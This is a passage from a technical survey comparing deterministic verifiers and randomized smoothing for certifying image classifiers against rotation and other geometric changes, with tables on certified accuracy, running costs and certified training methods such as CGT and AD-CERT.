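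DeepG could have done better on MNIST within that time. Fischer and colleagues had noted in 2020 that further refinement raises its result for ±30° from 87% to 97%. With the rotation range split into 1° pieces, DeepG later reached 98% in 211 seconds per image. The 85.8% result is therefore due more to the settings than to the limits of linear bounds.

The 10.6% for CIFAR-10 at ±30° is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used the networks supplied with DeepG's code, and DeepG's published rotation test on CIFAR-10 covers only ±10°. They report no attack on these networks at ±30°, so the CIFAR-10 network may really fail on many of the images. Their own ordinary network kept only 21.4% accuracy under attack at that range.

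The Semantify-NN figures are upper bounds on certified accuracy. Its code was not public, so Li and colleagues calculated the bounds from the average certified angles that Mohapatra and colleagues had published. For one MNIST network the average was 46.24°, so by Markov's inequality the share of images certified to at least 50° is at most 46.24/50, or 92.48%. The true share could be as low as zero, as it would be if every image had been certified to exactly 46.24°.

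The same study has one comparison in which both methods used the same trained networks, though for shifts by whole pixels rather than rotations. A program can test every such shift, so its result is exact. It certified 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images for shifts of up to 20 pixels and 43.2% of ImageNet images for shifts of up to 100. TSS, which takes a vote of the network's predictions over random shifts, certified 80.8% and 50.0%. Loose bounds cannot explain this gap, because the exhaustive result is exact. The vote is more robust than the network alone, so part of smoothing's advantage comes from changing the classifier.

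### What later deterministic results change

The next table adds FGV, on networks that Yang and colleagues trained for it, and Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues ran on DeepG's networks.

| Test | Tool | Accuracy without rotation | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correctly classified images | Test images | Seconds per image and graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ±50° | TSS | 99.4% | 97.4% | 98% | 500 | 20 (T4) |
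| MNIST ±30° | FGV | 99.1% | 94.2% | 95% | 10,000 | 0.00045 (A100) |
| MNIST ±30° | Super-DeepG | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100 | 0.40 (V100) |
| CIFAR-10 ±10° | TSS | 83.2% | 70.6% | 85% | 500 | 53 (T4) |
| CIFAR-10 ±10° | FGV | 80.5% | 63.2% | 79% | 10,000 | 0.465 (A100) |
| CIFAR-10 ±10° | Super-DeepG | 74% | 65% | 88% | 100 | 1.90 (V100) |

On MNIST, TSS no longer has the lead it had over DeepG at ±30°. On CIFAR-10, TSS still has the highest certified accuracy, but its network also classifies more images correctly. Super-DeepG certifies a slightly larger share of the images that its own network classifies correctly.

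The share of undecided images is a fairer measure of tightness because a better network does not improve the result. For CIFAR-10 at ±10°, this share is 1 image in 100 for DeepG's bounds and 5.8% for TSS. On this evidence, deterministic certificates for small networks are now at least as tight as those from smoothing and take much less time. The TSS paper's claim that its method is slightly faster than the alternatives no longer holds for these networks.

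Smoothing still has the best published results for wide ranges. TSS certified 96.6% of MNIST digits at ±60°. Fischer and colleagues allowed rotations of up to ±180°. Their DistSPT method certified 84% of digits over some range, and for at least half of those the range was the full circle. A perfect score over the full circle is impossible because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. For scaling by up to 30% on CIFAR-10, TSS certified 58.8% of images and DeepG certified none. Super-DeepG's CIFAR-10 test covers scaling by only 1%.

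The deterministic methods can in principle be applied to wide rotations of small pictures. Super-DeepG would need 100 pieces of 1° each to cover ±50°, which would take about 0.7 seconds per MNIST digit at its measured speed. Whether the certificates would succeed depends mostly on how the network behaves at those angles, which depends on its training.

Image and network size limit deterministic tools more firmly. On Tiny ImageNet at ±5°, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images, and FGV certified 17.4% on a larger network trained for it. TSS certified 30.4% on ImageNet, over a range six times as wide and with about twelve times as many pixels per image. No deterministic tool has a comparable published result for rotation with bilinear interpolation.

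### How far the figures can be compared

The published percentages have different denominators. DeepG's CIFAR-10 result at ±10° appears as 87.8% of the correctly classified images, as 65% of all test images, and as 62.5% in the TSS paper. The 62.5% is 87.8% of the network's 71.2% accuracy on the full test set. It cannot have been measured on the TSS paper's own sample of 500 images, because 62.5% of 500 is not a whole number. For MNIST, 86% and 87.8% are also the same result with different denominators.

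Small test sets add uncertainty. If 65 of 100 randomly chosen images pass, the 95% margin is about ±9 percentage points. TSS's 70.6% of 500 images has a margin of ±4 points, so chance could easily produce the difference between these two results. FGV's 63.2% of 10,000 images has a margin of only ±1 point, and TSS's lead over FGV is too large to be chance.

The deterministic tools usually take the first 100 test images instead of a random sample. Yang and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 with rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness changes combined, and certified 49% of the first 100 images but 42.3% of the full test set. Such differences matter less when two tools run on the same network and images, as DeepG and Super-DeepG did, because easy images then help both equally.

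The networks differ even more than the test sets. On CIFAR-10, TSS smoothed a 110-layer network, whereas DeepG's rotation test used a small convolutional one. TSS also trained its network on rotated and noisy images, with an extra loss term that encourages consistent predictions across noisy copies. The table therefore compares whole systems, including the network, its training and the certifier. Isolating the effect of the certifiers would require training one small network, certifying it directly, and then certifying its smoothed version.

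The images also differ, because DistSPT, IndivSPT and TSS use a circular mask. When Fischer and colleagues used the same mask with DeepG, DeepG certified 87 of 100 MNIST digits instead of 86, but only 32 of 100 CIFAR-10 images instead of 65. Training a new network on masked images did not help. That network classified 78 images correctly, but DeepG certified only 23 of them with the mask. Fischer and colleagues do not explain the drop, but because of it, requiring the same mask for both families of methods would strongly favour smoothing.

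The certificates also differ slightly in what they cover. The error bound of Fischer and colleagues includes the rounding of each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels. The deterministic pixel bounds describe unrounded values, so a rotated picture saved in the usual format could lie outside them by at most 0.002 per pixel. Widening the bounds by that amount would fix this.

Running times are the least comparable figures because the TSS, FGV and Super-DeepG experiments used three different graphics cards. A factor of two or three between tools may only reflect the hardware. The cards alone probably do not explain the factor of about 28 between TSS and Super-DeepG on CIFAR-10, but network size may explain much of it.

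### A cost model for certification and use

Time per certificate is only part of the cost, because a smoothed classifier also needs many runs of the network for every prediction. Suppose a developer certifies c test pictures before deployment and the system then makes m predictions. Let D and S be the times for one deterministic certificate and one smoothing certificate, t the time for one run of the network, and n the number of votes per prediction. If we ignore the time needed to rotate pictures or add noise, the totals are

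deterministic: c · D + m · t

smoothing: c · S + m · n · t

If D is larger than S, smoothing starts out cheaper, and the totals are equal at

m = c · (D − S) / ((n − 1) · t).

In a hypothetical example, a developer certifies 1,000 pictures with a network that takes 1 millisecond per run. Each deterministic certificate takes 100 seconds. Each smoothing certificate uses 10,000 runs, so it takes 10 seconds, and each later prediction uses 1,000 votes.

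| Predictions after deployment | Deterministic total | Smoothing total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 90,000 | 27.8 hours | 27.8 hours |
| 1 million | 28.1 hours | 281 hours |

A camera that takes 30 pictures per second produces 90,000 pictures in 50 minutes. After that, smoothing costs more, and the gap keeps growing. The crossing point depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Totals are equal after | At 30 pictures per second |
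|---|---|---|
| Deterministic certificate takes 2,000 seconds | 2.0 million predictions | 18 hours |
| Only 50 votes per prediction | 1.8 million predictions | 17 hours |
| Deterministic certificate takes 1 second | Never; it is cheaper from the start | – |

The last row is closest to the recent results for small networks. Super-DeepG takes less time per certificate on CIFAR-10 than TSS, so on those figures smoothing has no initial advantage. If no deterministic verifier can handle a network, D is effectively infinite and the totals never cross.

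A powerful graphics card can shorten the wait for a vote by processing all the copies in one batch, but processing them still uses capacity and energy that could serve other pictures. In the example, each prediction takes one second of total computing time, so a system that has to keep up with the camera would need 30 times the capacity needed for one run per millisecond.

The model does not cover systems that, like IndivSPT, certify every picture they receive.

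### Which guarantee suits which use

Runway detection, the goal of Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace lab ONERA, is a good application for deterministic certificates. But sampling error, their reason for ruling out smoothing, is a fairly weak objection because relatively few extra samples make it negligible.

Running time is a better reason. The developer can certify the network on the ground and spend hours on each test picture if necessary, but the computer on board has to process every picture promptly during the approach. A vote would multiply the computation on board by the number of samples, and it might end without a clear winner when the pilot needs an answer.

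This is still a plan, though. Cohen and colleagues certified classifiers of digits, small photographs and Tiny ImageNet images, and name object detection as the next step. A classifier should give the same label when the picture rotates, but the runway position that a detector returns should rotate with the picture, so the property to prove would have to change with the angle.

A real camera also does not reproduce the software's rotation exactly. Li and colleagues partly address this by allowing arbitrary pixel changes of Euclidean length up to 0.05 on top of rotation and brightness changes. This reduced certified accuracy from 70.2% to 64.2% on CIFAR-10 at ±10°, but only from 26.8% to 26.6% on ImageNet at ±30°. A deterministic verifier could make a similar allowance by widening its pixel bounds.

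Smoothing suits networks of ImageNet size, for which it is the only method with published certificates over a useful range of interpolated rotations. It also works when the user can query a network but cannot inspect its layers, for example because another company runs it. In both cases, the number of predictions should be small enough that there is time to compute the votes for each one. An archive that classifies a few thousand photographs a day is a good example, because a second per photograph is acceptable and a wrong label does little harm, though accuracy on upright photographs would be lower.

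## How the cost of certification limits robust training

The number of images a verifier can certify depends on both the verifier and how the network was trained. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the correct label scores poorly compared with the other labels. For each small batch of training images, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the loss, and changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and most networks in this research train for 70 to 240 epochs.

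Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each image, such as a rotation or pixel noise, and computes the loss on the changed image. Because the search may miss the worst change, this loss is only a lower bound on the worst possible loss. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. It runs a verifier to bound each label's score over the allowed changes, then computes the loss from the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bound for every other label.

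With two labels, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is

loss = ln(1 + exp(rival's score − correct label's score)).

Suppose that, over part of the rotation range, the verifier bounds the correct label's score between 2.0 and 3.0 and the rival's between 0.5 and 2.5. At the midpoints of these bounds, 2.5 and 1.5, the loss is 0.31. Certified training uses the worst case, 2.0 and 2.5, which gives a loss of 0.97. The worst-case margin is −0.5, so the verifier cannot yet certify this part of the range. Training can raise that margin by making the network more stable or by changing it so that the verifier's bounds are tighter.

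The bounds on the scores change with the weights, so the verifier has to run on every image in every epoch. It must also be differentiable, because training needs the gradient of the worst-case loss. Bound propagation is differentiable because it uses much the same operations as the network. A MILP solver's search through subproblems does not directly provide this gradient.

### Time per epoch

Yang and colleagues argue that earlier verifiers for rotation were too slow for robust training. The table converts their measured times into the time for one epoch. The DeepG times include the network check and cover the whole rotation range, ±30° for MNIST and ±10° for CIFAR-10. The Semantify-NN times are for computing constant pixel limits on a single piece of the range.

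| Verifier | Dataset | Measured time | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | MNIST, 60,000 images | 19.12 seconds per image | 13 days |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 78.18 seconds per image | 45 days |
| Semantify-NN, pixel limits only | MNIST | 33.10 seconds per batch of 256 | 2.2 hours |
| Semantify-NN, pixel limits only | CIFAR-10 | 22.81 seconds per batch of 128 | 2.5 hours |
| Semantify-NN, pixel limits only | Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 images | 62.83 seconds per batch of 128 | 13.6 hours |

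Yang and colleagues use a verifier in 85 epochs of training on MNIST and 90 on CIFAR-10. With DeepG as the verifier, those epochs would take about three years on MNIST and eleven on CIFAR-10.

A developer could avoid much of this work. If DeepG splits the range into ten pieces, training on one random piece per image instead of all ten would reduce the MNIST total to about four months. The pixel bounds also don't depend on the network's weights, so the developer could compute them once and store them. With ten pieces, DeepG's lines for MNIST would fill about 7.5 gigabytes. Storing them works less well for CIFAR-10, because training usually shifts and crops the pictures at random, and each new crop has different pixel curves.

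Computing the pixel limits with Semantify-NN's code would take about eight days for one MNIST network, nine days for one CIFAR-10 network and two and a half months for Tiny ImageNet. Before 2022, it was therefore feasible to train a single small network this way, but not to try many settings.

### Certified Geometric Training

Certified Geometric Training (CGT), the method of Yang and colleagues, makes the verifier fast enough by using FGV, their interval verifier for graphics cards. The loss they would ideally minimize divides the rotation range into K pieces and averages the worst-case loss over all of them:

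κ · loss(x) + (1 − κ) · (1/K) · Σ worst-case loss on piece k.

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of ordinary accuracy in the loss. Even FGV is too slow for this loss when K is large. For CIFAR-10 rotation, it takes 0.465 seconds per image to check 100,000 pieces, so the checks alone would take six and a half hours per epoch.

CGT therefore draws one random angle θ for each batch and uses only a small interval around it:

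κ · loss(x rotated by θ) + (1 − κ) · worst-case loss on [θ − ν, θ + ν].

An epoch then takes 3.46 seconds on MNIST and 6.06 seconds on CIFAR-10, and full training takes about 6 and 12 minutes, respectively, on one A100 graphics card. Training starts with the ordinary loss alone. After that, κ falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 while the interval widens from zero to its full width of 0.5° for MNIST rotation and 0.001° for CIFAR-10.

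For each MNIST picture, 85 random intervals of 0.5° cover at most about half of the 60° range. On CIFAR-10, 90 intervals of 0.001° cover less than half a percent of the 20° range. The network must therefore generalize from the few angles used to train it on each picture. The final certificates do not depend on this generalization, because FGV checks every piece of the range for every test picture.

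Yang and colleagues compared CGT with adversarially trained networks that they checked with DeepG. The DeepG shares are based on 100 test images, and the FGV shares on all 10,000.

| Dataset and transformation | Adversarial training and DeepG: accuracy / certified | CGT and FGV: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% / 86% | 99.1% / 94.2% |
| MNIST, translation by up to 2 pixels in each direction | 99.1% / 77% | 99.2% / 89.8% |
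| MNIST, rotation ±5°, scaling, contrast, brightness | 99.3% / 34% | 99.1% / 92.6% |
| MNIST, rotation ±2°, shearing, scaling, contrast, brightness | 99.2% / 72% | 99.1% / 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2% / 65% | 80.5% / 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing | 68.5% / 39% | 70.1% / 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±1°, scaling, contrast, brightness | 73.2% / 43% | 71.3% / 42.3% |

The advantage in the first row comes from DeepG's wide pieces, not from the training. With pieces of 1°, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certify 98 of 100 images on the adversarially trained MNIST network, more than FGV certifies on the CGT network. For CIFAR-10 rotation, both approaches certify 65 of the first 100 images, but the CGT network is nine percentage points more accurate on ordinary images. The largest gain, from 34% to 92.6%, is on MNIST for the combined changes with rotation of ±5°. Finer pieces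 might close part of that gap too, but with four parameters they would take DeepG much longer.

### Comparing ways to train

Yang and colleagues also trained the same networks in four ways and checked them all with FGV. The simplest, augmentation, transforms the training images at random. The other two baselines add pixel noise to these transformed images. One uses an adversarial search to find the noise, and the other uses IBP over a box that contains every noisy version.

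| Training | MNIST translation: accuracy / certified | Seconds per epoch | CIFAR-10 rotation: accuracy / certified | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 99.4% / 0% | 1.50 | 83.7% / 0.04% | 5.13 |
| Adversarial noise | 99.4% / 0% | 16.6 | 76.7% / 38.8% | 7.48 |
| IBP with noise | 98.5% / 82.6% | 2.53 | 62.2% / 46.4% | 5.44 |
| CGT | 99.2% / 89.8% | 3.25 | 80.5% / 63.2% | 6.06 |

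On CIFAR-10, an epoch of CGT takes only 18% longer than an epoch with augmentation. Both CGT times are also shorter than those for adversarial training, which runs the network forwards and backwards many times to find harmful noise. Certified training can therefore take less time than adversarial training if the verifier is fast enough.

The adversarially trained MNIST network scored 0% because FGV's interval bounds are too loose for a network that was not trained to satisfy them. The network may still be robust, since DeepG certified 77% of images for the same translation on an adversarially trained network.

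The comparison with IBP on CIFAR-10 favors CGT because the IBP network had to withstand pixel changes about 18 times as large. Yang and colleagues set the noise to 2/255 in either direction, so each pixel could vary over a width of about 0.016. In CGT's rotation training, the widest pixel intervals were about 0.0009. This difference probably explains much of the IBP network's low accuracy. On MNIST, where the intervals were more similar in size, CGT's lead in certified accuracy was 7 points, compared with 17 on CIFAR-10.

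The width of the training intervals also involves a trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy. For rotation with shearing on CIFAR-10, training on intervals as narrow as those in the final check gave 73.5% accuracy and 45.6% certified accuracy. The wider intervals that Yang and colleagues chose gave 70.1% and 51.0%. The widest they tried lowered both, to 66.6% and 50.8%.

### Larger pictures and steering angles

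CGT was the first deterministic method to certify geometric changes on Tiny ImageNet. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, and a much larger residual network, WideResNet.

| Network | Rotation ±5°: accuracy / certified | Scaling ±2%: accuracy / certified | Shearing ±2%: accuracy / certified | Seconds per epoch | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 26.0% / 13.1% | 26.1% / 15.2% | 27.3% / 18.7% | 49 | 4.4 GB |
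| WideResNet | 32.2% / 17.4% | 33.1% / 21.3% | 35.5% / 25.7% | 99, on four A100 cards | 34 GB |

The WideResNet's low accuracy is a more serious problem than its training time of a few hours. Its certified accuracy for rotation is about the same as Cohen and colleagues reached without geometric training, but it classified only 32% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 59% for their network.

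Memory may limit training on ImageNet sooner than time does. Interval propagation stores a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, which raised memory use on CIFAR-10 from 74 to 236 megabytes. The Tiny ImageNet networks took crops of 56 by 56 pixels, and a 224 by 224 picture has 16 times as many pixels.

CGT worked best on a task without class labels. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict a car's steering angle from a 66 by 200 pixel camera image, with rotations of up to 2° either way. The worst-case part of the loss is the average of the losses at the lower and upper limits of the predicted angle, which pulls both limits towards the correct value. The table gives the average errors for the ordinary prediction and for the worst angle within the certified limits.

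| Training | Ordinary error | Certified error | Width of the certified limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. Without CGT, the interval bounds exclude almost no steering angle, so they cannot show whether the network is safe. With CGT, the bounds are narrow, and the ordinary error is lower than with augmentation alone. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the network without CGT or dropout overfitted the training pictures, and training on intervals counteracted this.

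### Fast bounds for training, precise bounds for the final check

Training and final certification can use different verifiers. A loose bound is good enough for training if it moves the weights in a useful direction, and a slower verifier can then check the finished network once. The clearest evidence concerns pixel noise. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the leading methods under equal conditions and certified the networks with several verifiers.

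The table shows three of the methods on CIFAR-10 with noise of 2/255. IBP training uses interval bounds for the whole noise range, while SABR uses them only for a small box around an adversarial image. MTL-IBP mixes the loss from an adversarial search with a small share of the IBP loss. The complete verifier, MN-BaB, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound and ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

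| Training | Accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by the complete verifier | Undecided ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 1.0–1.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 1.4–2.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 1.5–3.4% |

CROWN-IBP uses IBP to bound the values inside the network and linear bounds only for the final scores. MTL-IBP yields the best network of the three, even though IBP, the verifier used in its training loss, certifies only 0.6% of the images after training. Certifying the same trained network with a different verifier raises that share to 64.4%.

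The last column shows why the complete verifier succeeds. The lower figure in each cell comes from trying random noise and the upper one from interval bounds. Each undecided ReLU adds a binary variable to a MILP or a possible split to branch-and-bound. Training with interval bounds narrows the range of each ReLU's input, so fewer stay undecided. In a network with 10,000 ReLUs, 1% undecided would mean 100 binary variables and 3.4% would mean 340.

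Adversarial training leaves more units undecided than IBP does, about three times as many in one of the MNIST comparisons. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network kept 72.4% accuracy under attack, but the complete verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within the time limit. Early in training, Mao and colleagues also add a loss term that controls which units are active, taken from earlier work by Shi and colleagues.

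The best results come from networks that are just simple enough for the final verifier to handle. The IBP network has the fewest undecided units and is the easiest of the three to verify, but its accuracy is 11 points lower than the MTL-IBP network's, and its certified accuracy is 8 points lower.

For rotation, too, a developer could train with FGV's intervals and certify with Super-DeepG's lines. Super-DeepG's lines had little advantage over FGV on networks trained with CGT, probably because CGT had adapted these networks to interval bounds. A loss with a smaller interval term, as in MTL-IBP, might produce more accurate networks that need the tighter bounds.

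### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Super-DeepG also makes it possible to use DeepG's tight linear bounds during training. At its measured speed, computing them for one random 1° piece of the rotation range per training image would take about 7 minutes per epoch on MNIST and 80 minutes on CIFAR-10. Ninety epochs on CIFAR-10 would take five days, which is long but possible.

Training with tighter bounds does not necessarily produce better networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations against pixel noise of 0.3. The certified share was 86.8% with IBP, 75.4% with CROWN-IBP and 70.2% with CROWN, although CROWN is by far the tightest of the three on an ordinary network. They also proved that a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse if training always found the best possible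 weights, so the difficulty must lie in finding those weights by following gradients.

Jovanović and colleagues name two causes, jumps in the bounds and high sensitivity to the weights. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, illustrate the jumps with a network that has one unit and one weight w:

output = max(x + w, 0) + 1, for x from −1 to 1.

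If w is between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1, and IBP computes exactly that bound. DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, uses a lower line of slope 0 or 1. For w at or below zero it uses slope 0 and also gets the bound 1. For w just above zero it switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to w, so at w = 0.01 the bound is 0.01 instead of 1.

The gradient of this bound reflects only its slow growth as w increases, not the jump to 1 that a tiny decrease in w would cause. A large network has many such jumps. The tight relaxations also make the loss curve more sharply as the weights change, which creates poor local minima where training can get stuck.

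Balauca and colleagues smooth out the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. (This affects only training, and the result is an ordinary network, not a smoothed classifier.) One version, PGPE, estimates the gradient from losses alone, so it works even with verifiers that are not differentiable. It evaluates the loss for 256 random changes of the weights at each step. The other version, RGS, averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights and is up to 40 times as fast. These are the certified accuracies for a small MNIST network and noise of 0.1:

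| Relaxation in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.8% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| DeepPoly | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

With smoothing, the tightest relaxation instead produces the best network. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 59.3% on a network with 1.25 million parameters, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP. The advantage did not hold at 8/255, where a small network trained with DeepPoly and PGPE reached 22.2%, compared with 25.7% for ordinary IBP training.

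Computing time limits robust training. Balauca and colleagues could not use DeepPoly to train CNN7, which has 17 million parameters, because computing the bounds takes too long. MTL-IBP, which uses a looser relaxation, reaches more than 63% on that network. Training a large network with a loose relaxation still gives better results than training a small one with a tight relaxation.

All these experiments concern pixel noise. For rotation, the paradox may apply only to the part of the verifier that propagates bounds through the network. Jumps like the one in the example arise when a bound depends on the weights. Pixel bounds depend only on the picture and the angles, so tightening them cannot by itself cause such jumps. A network might therefore train well with precise pixel bounds and IBP. Yang and colleagues used only FGV's pixel bounds, so their results do not show whether it would.

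### Training a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing needs no certifier during training, because the base classifier only has to label randomly perturbed images correctly. Training therefore perturbs each image at random and uses the ordinary loss. If the smoothed classifier takes a vote over rotation angles, the training images are randomly rotated. TSS takes its vote over pixel noise, so it trains on rotated images with added noise.

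Training with one random copy per picture takes about as long as training with ordinary augmentation. The consistency term in TSS's loss compares predictions for at least two noisy copies of the same picture, so each training step takes about twice as long or more. For comparison, Mao and colleagues estimate that a step takes twice as long with IBP as with ordinary training, four times as long with CROWN-IBP, and ten times as long with MTL-IBP and an eight-step adversarial search.

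The number of epochs can differ too. In experiments on pixel noise, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used 90 epochs of ordinary training on noisy images for a smoothed classifier and 200 epochs for CROWN-IBP, both with versions of ResNet-18. If each CROWN-IBP step takes four times as long, its training took about nine times as much computing.

Running the full vote during training would be as impractical as running DeepG. At the 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image that Lin and colleagues measured, an epoch would take almost six days. Smoothing doesn't need the full vote during training, because agreement on single random copies already improves the vote.

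Smoothing has scaled to ImageNet because training takes little compute, but this does not guarantee better certificates. Mao and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with those of a recent smoothing method for perturbations bounded separately at each pixel. With a bound of 2/255, the best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 52.0%, compared with 64.4% for MTL-IBP; at 8/255, the figures were 14.6% and 35.4%. This ranking does not carry over to rotation, where TSS smooths over a different kind of noise and has to cover only one path of images.

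### What limits certified training in 2026

The newest results, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), also cover only pixel noise. The paper's method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network adversarially. It then trains a second network to give attacked images the scores that the teacher gives the clean ones, and adds an IBP term to the loss. All networks in the table are CNN7, and the figures for ordinary and IBP training come from Mao and colleagues.

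| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training: accuracy | IBP: accuracy / certified | AD-CERT: accuracy / under attack / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.5% / 93.8% | 98.9% / 94.6% / 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 67.5% / 56.0% | 79.2% / 68.4% / 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 53.7% / 36.7% / 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 26.8% / 19.8% | 40.1% / 31.1% / 28.2% |

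Accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points, so even a perfect verifier with unlimited time could raise certified accuracy on these networks by no more than that. The loss of ordinary accuracy is much larger, at 12 points on CIFAR-10 with weak noise and 38 with strong noise.

Verification still affects that loss indirectly. Reducing the weight of the IBP term makes a network more accurate and, up to a point, also raises its certified accuracy. If the weight is reduced further, the verifier can no longer prove much, and certified accuracy collapses. A more powerful verifier would allow a lower weight and therefore more accurate networks. The teacher for weak noise on CIFAR-10 shows how much there is to gain. It has 88.7% accuracy, and 72.4% under attack, both higher than AD-CERT's figures, but the verifier cannot certify it.

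Slow verification also makes it hard to choose between networks. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 2/255, Melis and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train a network and 3 days to certify it on the test set, so they kept their search for good settings short and relied on quicker indicators, such as the share of undecided ReLUs. With DeepG, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for rotation would take nine days per network, so researchers tested only 100.

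Mao and colleagues found that many papers quote older results because rerunning them takes so much computing, which makes comparisons between methods weak. On MNIST with noise of 0.3, the best later methods led IBP by 0.52 points in the published figures, but by 0.15 points after Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods with equal care.

Some images seem to be hard for every method. Mao and colleagues tried to certify six CIFAR-10 networks, each trained differently, for noise of 2/255. They could not certify any of the six on 2,350 of the 10,000 test images. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been about 35 such images.

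CGT predates most of these improvements. Yang and colleagues' paper introducing it cited a certified accuracy of 15.9% for a WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet with noise of 1/255, and AD-CERT now reaches 28.2% with the smaller CNN7. Newer losses could also help with rotation, since the only change needed is to replace the noise box with CGT's small interval of angles. But training against pixel noise is not a substitute for training on those intervals. Mao and colleagues found that training against pixel noise made networks less resistant to changes in brightness and contrast than ordinary training did.
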